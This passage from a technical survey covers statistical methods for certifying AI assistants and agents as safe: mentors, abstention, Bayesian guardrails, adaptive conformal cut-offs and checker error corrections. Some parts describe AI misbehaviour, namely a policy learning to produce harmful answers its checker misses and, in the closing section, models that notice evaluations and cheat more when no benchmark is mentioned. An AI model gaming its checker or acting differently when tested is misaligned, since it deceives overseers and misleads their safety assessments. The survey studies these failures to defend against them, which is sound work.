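| 1 million | 10% | 10⁻¹⁹ | no useful bound |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.13 |

In the second row, the total risk from all live steps is at most one in a million. The T^(5/6) rate may also be improvable, since similar problems allow T^(2/3).

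The weak point is that the learner relies on an inspector to recognise a risk of one in 10¹⁸, which no sample of outcomes could reveal. The learner's risk estimates must also be high enough for every dangerous action before anyone has inspected it, which would probably take many labelled examples from people or simulations. Finally, the learner needs an action that is always safe. A hospital assistant can decline to answer, but a car in moving traffic cannot safely do nothing.

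### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A *mentor* is a person or trusted policy that can act on the agent's behalf. By letting the mentor act in a dangerous situation, the agent learns what to do there without experimenting.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. The rate of these requests approaches zero, and Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The researchers tested Mentee in a grid of 100 squares, about a fifth of which held traps that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on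 its own beliefs, because only its exploration is guaranteed to be safe.

Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal. They want the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor throughout, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They first prove that occasional help is not enough in general. Suppose that situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and that the right choice between two actions in one section gives no clue about any other. In a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there, so about 450,000 of its choices are wrong. If each wrong choice adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although a mentor would certainly have avoided it.

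The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn and if similar situations call for similar actions. The second assumption, *local generalisation*, means that copying the mentor's action from a situation x units away changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · x. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a method with three parts:

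- At random steps, the agent asks the mentor what to do and uses the answers to train a predictor of the mentor's actions.
- At every step, the predictor proposes an action, and the agent looks for a similar stored situation where the mentor took that action.
- If the nearest one is within a set distance, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the result.

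Random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds. Over a million steps, with situations described by a single number and L = 1, the agent asks at random on about 3.2% of steps and makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The distance limit is 0.001, so each mistake adds at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, or 3.2% in total.

With n numbers, the random question rate and the total extra risk are both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)):

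| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

Both fall in longer runs because the operator sets the distance limit and the question rate to suit the planned length. But an agent that needs ten numbers to describe a situation still asks the mentor on more than a quarter of a trillion steps.

The 2025 paper also covers environments where the agent can never return to its starting point. One mistake there can lose all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn. This multiplies the bound by about T, giving a total regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The average regret per step still approaches zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier results of this kind that use outside help, and both assume a finite number of situations.

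The authors do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. This amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If always following the mentor would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, the agent's chance may be slightly above 5%.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

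If nobody is available to help, the agent can sometimes decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the agent can abstain on an input, for a reward of zero, or commit to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily far below zero. It observes the policy's reward only when it commits. The policy is known to do well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

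Two results show when caution is necessary and when it does not help. First, if the average distance of inputs from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Common bandit algorithms commit on the first step because they begin by trying every action. Second, suppose that every input in a run of T steps is T units away from the familiar one. If the policy is good there, an agent that always abstains loses a reward of T. If the policy is bad, a single commitment can lose LT − 1. No algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero in both cases.

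The algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and divides it into small cubes. It then applies these rules:

1. If the input lies outside the region, abstain.
2. If it lies inside, compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's reward in that cube, with an allowance for variation within the cube.
3. If the bound is negative, abstain in that cube from then on. Otherwise commit, and update the estimate with the result.

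Unlike the certified safe sets in the previous section, the trusted region can contain harmful inputs, and the agent keeps acting on them until it has evidence of harm. Only the size of each loss is limited. With L = 1 and a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so one mistake can lose roughly 14 times the largest possible reward. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in the strictest sense, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. To rule out deaths, the trusted region would have to exclude every input that could cause one, and the operator would have to know the region's boundary in advance.

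For inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(input outside the region).

The second term is the benefit lost by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the region shrinks as T grows, so the average regret approaches zero, but this can take an extremely long time. If the constants are 1, the first term falls below T after about 25 million steps for n = 1 and about 10²⁰ steps for n = 2.

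The proof requires independent inputs, and the algorithm must be given L and the size of the noise. Abstaining must also be harmless, but refusing to advise a patient who needs urgent help can cause harm.

### Refusing actions that a plausible theory predicts to be harmful

An agent can also compare theories of how the world works. It starts with a *prior*, which gives each theory a probability before any data arrive, and updates these probabilities with the data to get a *posterior*.

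*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses such beliefs to make an agent pessimistic. The agent takes its most probable theories until they cover, say, 95% of its posterior, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is never the first to cause an event of a specified kind. Designers only need to choose a class of events broad enough to include the event, without describing it. But the mentor might cause the event first, after which the guarantee no longer covers it. The calculations are also intractable in general.

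*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an agent proposes. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any remaining theory gives the action a probability of harm above the threshold τ.

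Take four theories and a threshold of 5%:

| Posterior of the theory | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 33% | 1% |
| 9% | 9.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 60% |

With c = 5%, the guardrail drops the last theory and allows the action, because the highest remaining prediction is 4%. With c = 0.5%, it keeps all four theories and blocks the action. The posterior-weighted average prediction is only 1.3%, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the action.

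Write P* for the prior probability of the true theory. If c is below δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the posterior therefore stays at or above δP*, and so above c, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the running total cannot exceed 100%, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory. The data need not be independent, so the agent may change its behaviour as it learns.

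The operator has to choose c without knowing which theory is true, and so needs a lower limit on P*. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, c must be below about 0.005%. A theory with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 could then block an action. If the true theory has a prior of zero, there is no guarantee. A broader set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it usually gives each theory a smaller prior, which makes the guardrail stricter.

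For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound. After enough observations, the guardrail can rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each action. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

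With a very small c, the guardrail refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c close to 1, it refused few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true risk was 50%. At intermediate values of c, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the theorem gives no guarantee once c exceeds about 0.001. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a guardrail can offer a useful guarantee while still allowing a useful amount of reward.

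A harm threshold for each action, like any limit on a rate, does not limit the total risk over many actions. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per action.

Bengio and colleagues give no bound on how often the guardrail needlessly refuses harmless actions. A simple theory might fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is dangerous. If the theory can be refuted only by trying that action, the guardrail prevents the trial and the refusals continue. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also leave open how to calculate the posteriors efficiently and how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of them. An agent might learn to exploit those errors.

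### What replaces the dangerous data

Each approach replaces dangerous trials with a different source of information:

| Source of information | What must be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An inspector can see the risk without causing harm, and advance estimates never understate the need to inspect | Steps that produce no live output |
| A mentor | The mentor is safe, and the agent recognises unfamiliar situations | The mentor's time |
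| Similarity, with the option to abstain | Reward changes gradually, and abstaining is harmless | Lost benefit on unfamiliar inputs, and limited losses on familiar ones |
| A prior over theories | The true theory is included, with a known minimum prior | Needless refusals and heavy computation |

In the hospital example, a pharmacist can use existing medical knowledge to recognise a fatal dosage in the assistant's draft, so no patient has to receive it. Where the danger depends on how the patient reacts, a doctor acting as mentor can still help if the assistant detects that the case is unfamiliar. Similarity assumptions and priors take less human time, but an operator cannot safely confirm them in the cases that matter most. For example, harmless results at familiar doses would not reveal that a slightly higher dose is lethal.

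None of these approaches can guarantee a minimum exploration rate above zero for live actions that might be catastrophic, but they can keep a minimum rate of inspections or of questions to a mentor.

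## Conditions under which a certificate stops being true

If one of a certificate's assumptions fails, the certificate may be wrong with probability close to one, and the data used to produce it may not show that anything is wrong.

### Drift in users or in the world

Suppose the assistant passes the 650-trial test with a true harm rate of 3%. Most of its questions are routine, and the rest are about combining medicines. The hospital then opens a clinic for older patients, who ask about combinations more often:

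| Kind of question | Harm rate | Share during the test | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Combining medicines | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| All questions | | 3% harmful | 6% harmful |

The certificate became false when the share of questions about combinations passed 40%, because the test questions no longer resembled the questions in use. The model and its harm rate on each kind of question stayed the same. Drift also raises the trusted policy's overall harm rate, from 1% to 1.75% if its rate is 0.5% on routine questions and 3% on combinations. The largest safe exploration floor for an unknown model then falls from 4.0% to 3.3%.

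The operator can detect a change in the mix of questions without any harm labels. In this case, questions about combinations would rise from about 20 in 100 to about 50 in 100. But if new medical guidance makes old answers wrong, the mix stays the same and only fresh checks can reveal the problem. One simple alarm goes off when 25 or more of the last 500 checked answers are harmful. At a harm rate of 3%, it gives a false alarm in about 1% of batches of 500, and at 6% it goes off in about 85%. If the operator checks 10% of answers, it takes 5,000 answers to fill a batch. At a 6% harm rate, about 50 more of those 5,000 would be harmful than the threshold allows.

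One of the two earlier repairs that Gibbs and Candès discuss is to reweight the old data by how much more or less common each kind of case has become. Suppose 1,000 labelled answers from the test period include 8 harmful routine answers and 22 harmful answers about combinations. Routine questions have since fallen from 80% to 50% of the total, so their weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Questions about combinations have risen from 20% to 50%, so their weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted total is 60 harmful answers, which gives the correct estimate of 6%. The uneven weights add noise, so the 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. The method also requires that the operator know the new shares accurately and that the harm rate for each kind of question has not changed.

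The other repair is to certify a stricter threshold in advance. If drift replaces at most 2% of cases, the harm rate can rise by at most two percentage points, so a certificate for 3% still guarantees a rate below 5%. The shortest test then needs 99 harmless trials instead of 59. The change in the table replaced 30% of cases, which is far too many for this repair.

### A cut-off that follows the drift

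Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, doesn't require the operator to know how large the drift is. It was designed for models that predict a range of values, such as tomorrow's share-price volatility, where an error is a result outside the range. For the assistant, let s be a setting at which it withholds every answer if s is zero or less and releases more as s rises. Count withheld answers as harmless. After each outcome, the rule is

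sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + γ(τ − Yₜ),

where Yₜ is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With τ = 5% and γ = 0.005, a harmful outcome lowers the setting by 0.475 percentage points and a harmless one raises it by 0.025. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore cancel one harmful outcome.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

Σ (Yₜ − τ) = (s₁ − s_T₊₁) / γ.

The left side is the number of harmful outcomes above the permitted 5%. The setting can never fall below −γ, because below zero the assistant withholds everything, so no harm occurs and the setting rises again. With a starting setting of 5%, the right side is therefore at most (0.05 + 0.005)/0.005 = 11. This argument makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so it holds under any drift. The excess harm rate is then at most 11/T, which is tighter than the earlier limit of 191/T because that limit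 also covers error rates that are too low. After 1,000 outcomes, the observed harm rate can be at most 6.1%, compared with 24% under the earlier limit.

The limit of 11 applies to the total since the start, so a long run of harmless outcomes allows a later burst of harmful ones. After 3,800 harmless outcomes in a row, the setting has risen from 5% to 100%. If every released answer were then harmful, the assistant would give 211 harmful answers before it withheld everything. Harmful answers would still make up only 5.3% of all 4,011 outcomes. The operator should also cap the setting at 100%, because otherwise it could keep rising during a year without harm and allow an even longer burst.

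A larger step size shortens such a burst. With γ = 0.05, it would end after 22 harmful answers. But a single harmful answer would lower the setting from 5% to 0.25%, so the assistant would swing between releasing many answers and very few. Gibbs and Candès's theory suggests a step size proportional to the square root of how much the ideal setting shifts between steps.

In tests on 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10%, the rule performed well on all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On the four stocks shown in detail, its error rate over two-year periods stayed within the range expected by chance, while the error rate of a method with a fixed setting strayed far from the target.

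### A safety filter with a soft guarantee

A safety filter lets a robot follow its task policy and switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the adaptive rule to such a filter. Its method, ACoFi, uses a learned score that predicts how far the robot will stay from failure. Such filters usually switch at a fixed score, but a learned score is least reliable in situations that were rare in training.

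ACoFi works as follows:

1. After each action, it compares the predicted score with an updated score based on what the robot now observes. It records by how much the prediction was too optimistic.
2. From these records, it calculates an allowance for error. The adaptive rule enlarges the allowance after an error that exceeds it and reduces the allowance after other steps.
3. It subtracts the allowance from the score of the next task action. If the result is below the required level, the backup policy acts instead.

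Suppose the next action has a score of 0.30, and the task policy may act only if the score minus an allowance is at least 0.10. With an allowance of 0.15, the result is 0.15, so the task policy may act. If several bad surprises raise the allowance to 0.25, the result falls to 0.05 and the backup policy takes over.

In the long run, the error exceeds the allowance in at most a share τ of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". It concerns the learned score rather than actual collisions, and they do not certify the backup policy. The paper applies the limit both to all steps together and to the task policy's own steps. If the task policy controlled only a fifth of the steps, a 5% limit on all steps alone could allow excessive errors in a quarter of the task policy's steps.

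In simulations of a car and a robot navigation task, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data.

### Wrong action probabilities in the records

Importance weights are correct only if the recorded probabilities are. Suppose the records state that each question had a 10% chance of going to the new model, but a server fault returned half of those questions to the trusted policy. The true probability was 5%. Among 10,000 answers, the new model gave 500, of which 40 were harmful. To estimate the harm rate of always using the new model, the operator should count each harmful answer as 1/0.05 = 20:

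| Probability used | Weight | Weighted harmful answers | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (recorded) | 10 | 400 | 4% |
| 5% (true) | 20 | 800 | 8% |

The wrong record halves the estimate and makes an unsafe model look safe. More data would only make the operator more confident in that estimate.

This error is easy to detect by counting. The records imply about 1,000 answers from the new model, give or take 30, but there are only 500. Equivalently, the average importance weight over all answers should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5. The operator should repeat the count for each group of users, because errors can cancel out. Suppose half of the questions are about children, the recorded probability is 10% for everyone, and the true probabilities are 5% for children and 15% for adults. The total count is then as expected. But if the new model's harm rate is 14% for children and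 2% for adults, the estimated harm rate is 5% when the true rate is 8%.

The best repair is to record the probability just before the user sees the answer, after any program that could change the choice has run. If every old record is wrong by the same factor, the operator can divide the weighted harm by the total weight. In the table's example, 400/5,000 gives the correct 8%. This division does not help in the example with children and adults, and its estimate is slightly biased in small samples.

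The operator can also estimate the true probabilities from the records, but this weakens the guarantee. Jin and Egami show this for conformal policy learning, their method for deciding who should receive a treatment. Its harm limit holds for any sample size when the probabilities are known, but when they are estimated it holds only asymptotically, and only if the model of the probabilities or the model of the outcomes is accurate. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate moderately exceeded the 5% limit.

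### Harm that the checker misses

Suppose the checker misses one harmful answer in five and never flags a harmless one. If it flags 5% of answers, the true harm rate is

5% / 0.8 = 6.25%.

A certificate for "at most 5% flagged" can then hold even though true harm exceeds 5%. To keep true harm to 5%, the operator must hold the flagged rate to 4%.

People can detect the problem by reviewing answers that the checker passed. In this example, about 1.3% of those answers are harmful, so reviewing 226 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

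Most checkers also raise false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of error when a language model acts as the checker. Let d be the share of harmful answers that it flags and f the share of harmless ones. A true harm rate of τ then produces a flagged rate of

f + (d − f)τ.

With a detection rate of d = 80%, a false-alarm rate of f = 2% and a harm threshold of τ = 5%, the flagged rate at the threshold is 5.9%. If the false-alarm rate is really 1%, the same flagged rate means a true harm rate of 6.2%, so an error of one percentage point in f can put the policy over the threshold.

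Feng and colleagues estimate d and f from a small set of answers that people have also labelled, and lower the permitted flagged rate to allow for uncertainty. The next table applies their formula to 500 answers labelled by people, 17 of them harmful, and 10,000 answers labelled only by the checker. For δ = 5%, it shows how low the true harm rate must be for a policy to have an even chance of passing:

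| Evidence | True harm rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 3.4% |
| With a checker that has d = 80%, f = 2% | 3.3% |
| With a checker that has d = 95%, f = 1% | 4.0% |
| With d = 80%, f = 2%, both known exactly | 4.5% |

The weaker checker's 10,000 labels add nothing, because 17 harmful examples are too few to measure its errors well. Feng and colleagues prove that a checker must reach a certain quality to improve on the human labels alone.

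The correction also assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates in both sets of answers. Training can break this assumption if the same checker provides the policy's reward, as it does for the hospital's language model. The policy may learn to produce harmful answers that the checker misses. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, a flagged rate of 4% means 8% true harm instead of 5%. The operator then has to pay for new human labels after each substantial update.

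### Harm that appears late

An operator who counts every answer without a complaint as harmless will underestimate harm that takes time to appear. Suppose 6% of answers are harmful, but only 40% of the harm comes to light within a week. A week after 1,000 answers, the operator has seen 24 of the 60 harmful outcomes, so the harm rate appears to be 2.4%. A betting test would count the other 36 as harmless and gain wealth from them.

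The operator can detect this by following one batch of answers for several weeks to see whether the count keeps rising. The safest fix is to leave each answer out of the test until its reporting period has ended. With a 30-day period and 10,000 questions a week, the assistant gives about 43,000 answers before the first one enters the test. The operator could instead divide the early count by 40%, but a new policy may cause harms that take longer to appear than the old ones did.

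Delay also weakens the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, which uses each outcome to set the next cut-off. If outcomes arrive D answers late, the assistant can keep giving harmful answers before the cut-off changes. The limit on excess harmful outcomes then rises from 11 to 11 + D. With a delay of 43,000 answers, the rule gives almost no protection.

### Harm outside the checker's scope

The hospital's verifier would pass an answer that is medically correct but persuades a frightened patient not to see a doctor. If 3% of answers have errors that the verifier looks for and another 4% discourage necessary care, the true harm rate is 7%. Better statistics can't correct this, because the labels contain no information about the second kind of harm.

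Someone has to look for harms that are not on the list. Reviewers who read 74 random answers without a fixed checklist have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a harm that affects 4% of answers, provided they would recognise it. If they find a new harm, the operator must add it to the criterion, relabel old answers and obtain a new certificate. The cap on probability ratios described earlier is an exception, because it also limits unlisted harms.

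### Individuals who are worse off

A new policy can lower the harm rate and still hurt patients the old policy would have left unharmed. Suppose the old policy harms 10% of patients and the new one harms 6%. The share of patients who are worse off under the new policy could be anywhere from zero, if the old policy would have harmed all of that 6% too, to the full 6%, if it would have harmed none of them. No experiment can directly measure this share, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under the other policy.

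Information about patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients are young. The old policy harms 20% of young patients and no older ones, while the new policy harms 12% of older patients and no young ones. The overall rates are again 10% and 6%, but every patient harmed by the new policy would have been unharmed under the old one, so exactly 6% of patients are worse off.

Conformal policy learning limits the probability that a person receives a treatment and has a worse outcome than without it. For outcomes that are either good or bad, the method works as follows:

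1. It estimates each person's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment from one part of the data. It then ranks people by expected benefit relative to the highest possible risk of harm.
2. In a separate set of records from a randomised trial, it marks everyone whom the treatment might harm. These are treated people with a bad outcome and untreated people with a good one.
3. For each kind of person, it keeps the records from whichever group, treated or untreated, gives the tighter limit on harm.
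4. For a new person, it counts the marked records that rank at least as high. It adds one to this count and to the total number of records, then divides the first by the second. If the result is at most τ, the person receives the treatment.

With 999 records and τ = 2.5%, a new person can receive the treatment if at most 24 marked records rank at least as high as theirs, since counting the new person makes 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%. Everyone whom the treatment would harm is marked, along with many people whom it would not. The limit therefore holds even if the estimates in the first step are poor.

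The proof assumes that treatment probabilities are known, that new people come from the same population as the trial, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples, and it covers everyone, treated or not. If only 10% of people receive the treatment, a 2.5% limit could allow harm to a quarter of those treated. Jin and Egami explain how to apply the limit to a particular group using only that group's records. If the group is a quarter of the population, the operator needs four times as much data in total to have the same number of records.

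They applied the method to a trial in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The limit on harm was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
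| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The method kept most of the benefit by leaving out 62 people. The harm figures are cautious estimates, so the true rates may be lower. They also have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the evidence that the method met the limit comes mainly from the proof.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider treatments that continue over many steps. They compare each action with a reference action, such as medication instead of surgery, and count harm when the person's outcome at that step is worse than it would have been under the reference. Their method multiplies the estimated probability of harm by a number β, subtracts the result from each recorded outcome, and learns the policy with the highest adjusted total.

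To estimate the probability of harm, they assume a correlation, ρ, between the two outcomes that the same person would have under the two actions. No data can reveal ρ, and it matters a great deal. Suppose surgery improves the outcome by 1 on average and the outcomes under both actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The formula in the paper then gives:

| Assumed correlation ρ | People worse off with surgery |
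|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

The same observations fit every row. Li and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible values of ρ.

The bounds on regret and excess harm shrink as the data grow. The proofs assume that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, that the value of an action is linear in known features, and that the estimates of harm are accurate. The bound on excess harm compares the learned policy's harm with that of the best policy for the same β. It does not guarantee that harm stays below a chosen threshold τ, so the operator has to find a suitable β.

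In a test on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 26.8% and an average outcome score of 6.06. The new method, tested with three values of β and three of ρ, had harm rates between 6.5% and 13.0% and scores between 4.90 and 5.70, so none of its nine versions would meet a 5% threshold. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the same 26.8% for every value of ρ, although its formula for harm depends on ρ.

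Nobody can observe how the two outcomes overlap. Conformal policy learning prepares for the worst possible overlap and so withholds some harmless treatments. The method of Li and colleagues can treat more people if the assumed correlation ρ is high, but it underestimates harm if the true correlation is lower.

### Policies that recognise a test

Test data do not represent actual use if a policy behaves better when it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Considering this does not necessarily change behaviour, but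 it can. In a small experiment described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the related model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Comparing runs with and without such a cue can reveal the problem. More realistic tests help, but the surest remedy is to check random outputs from actual use, although this exposes users to the policy before the operator knows its harm rate.
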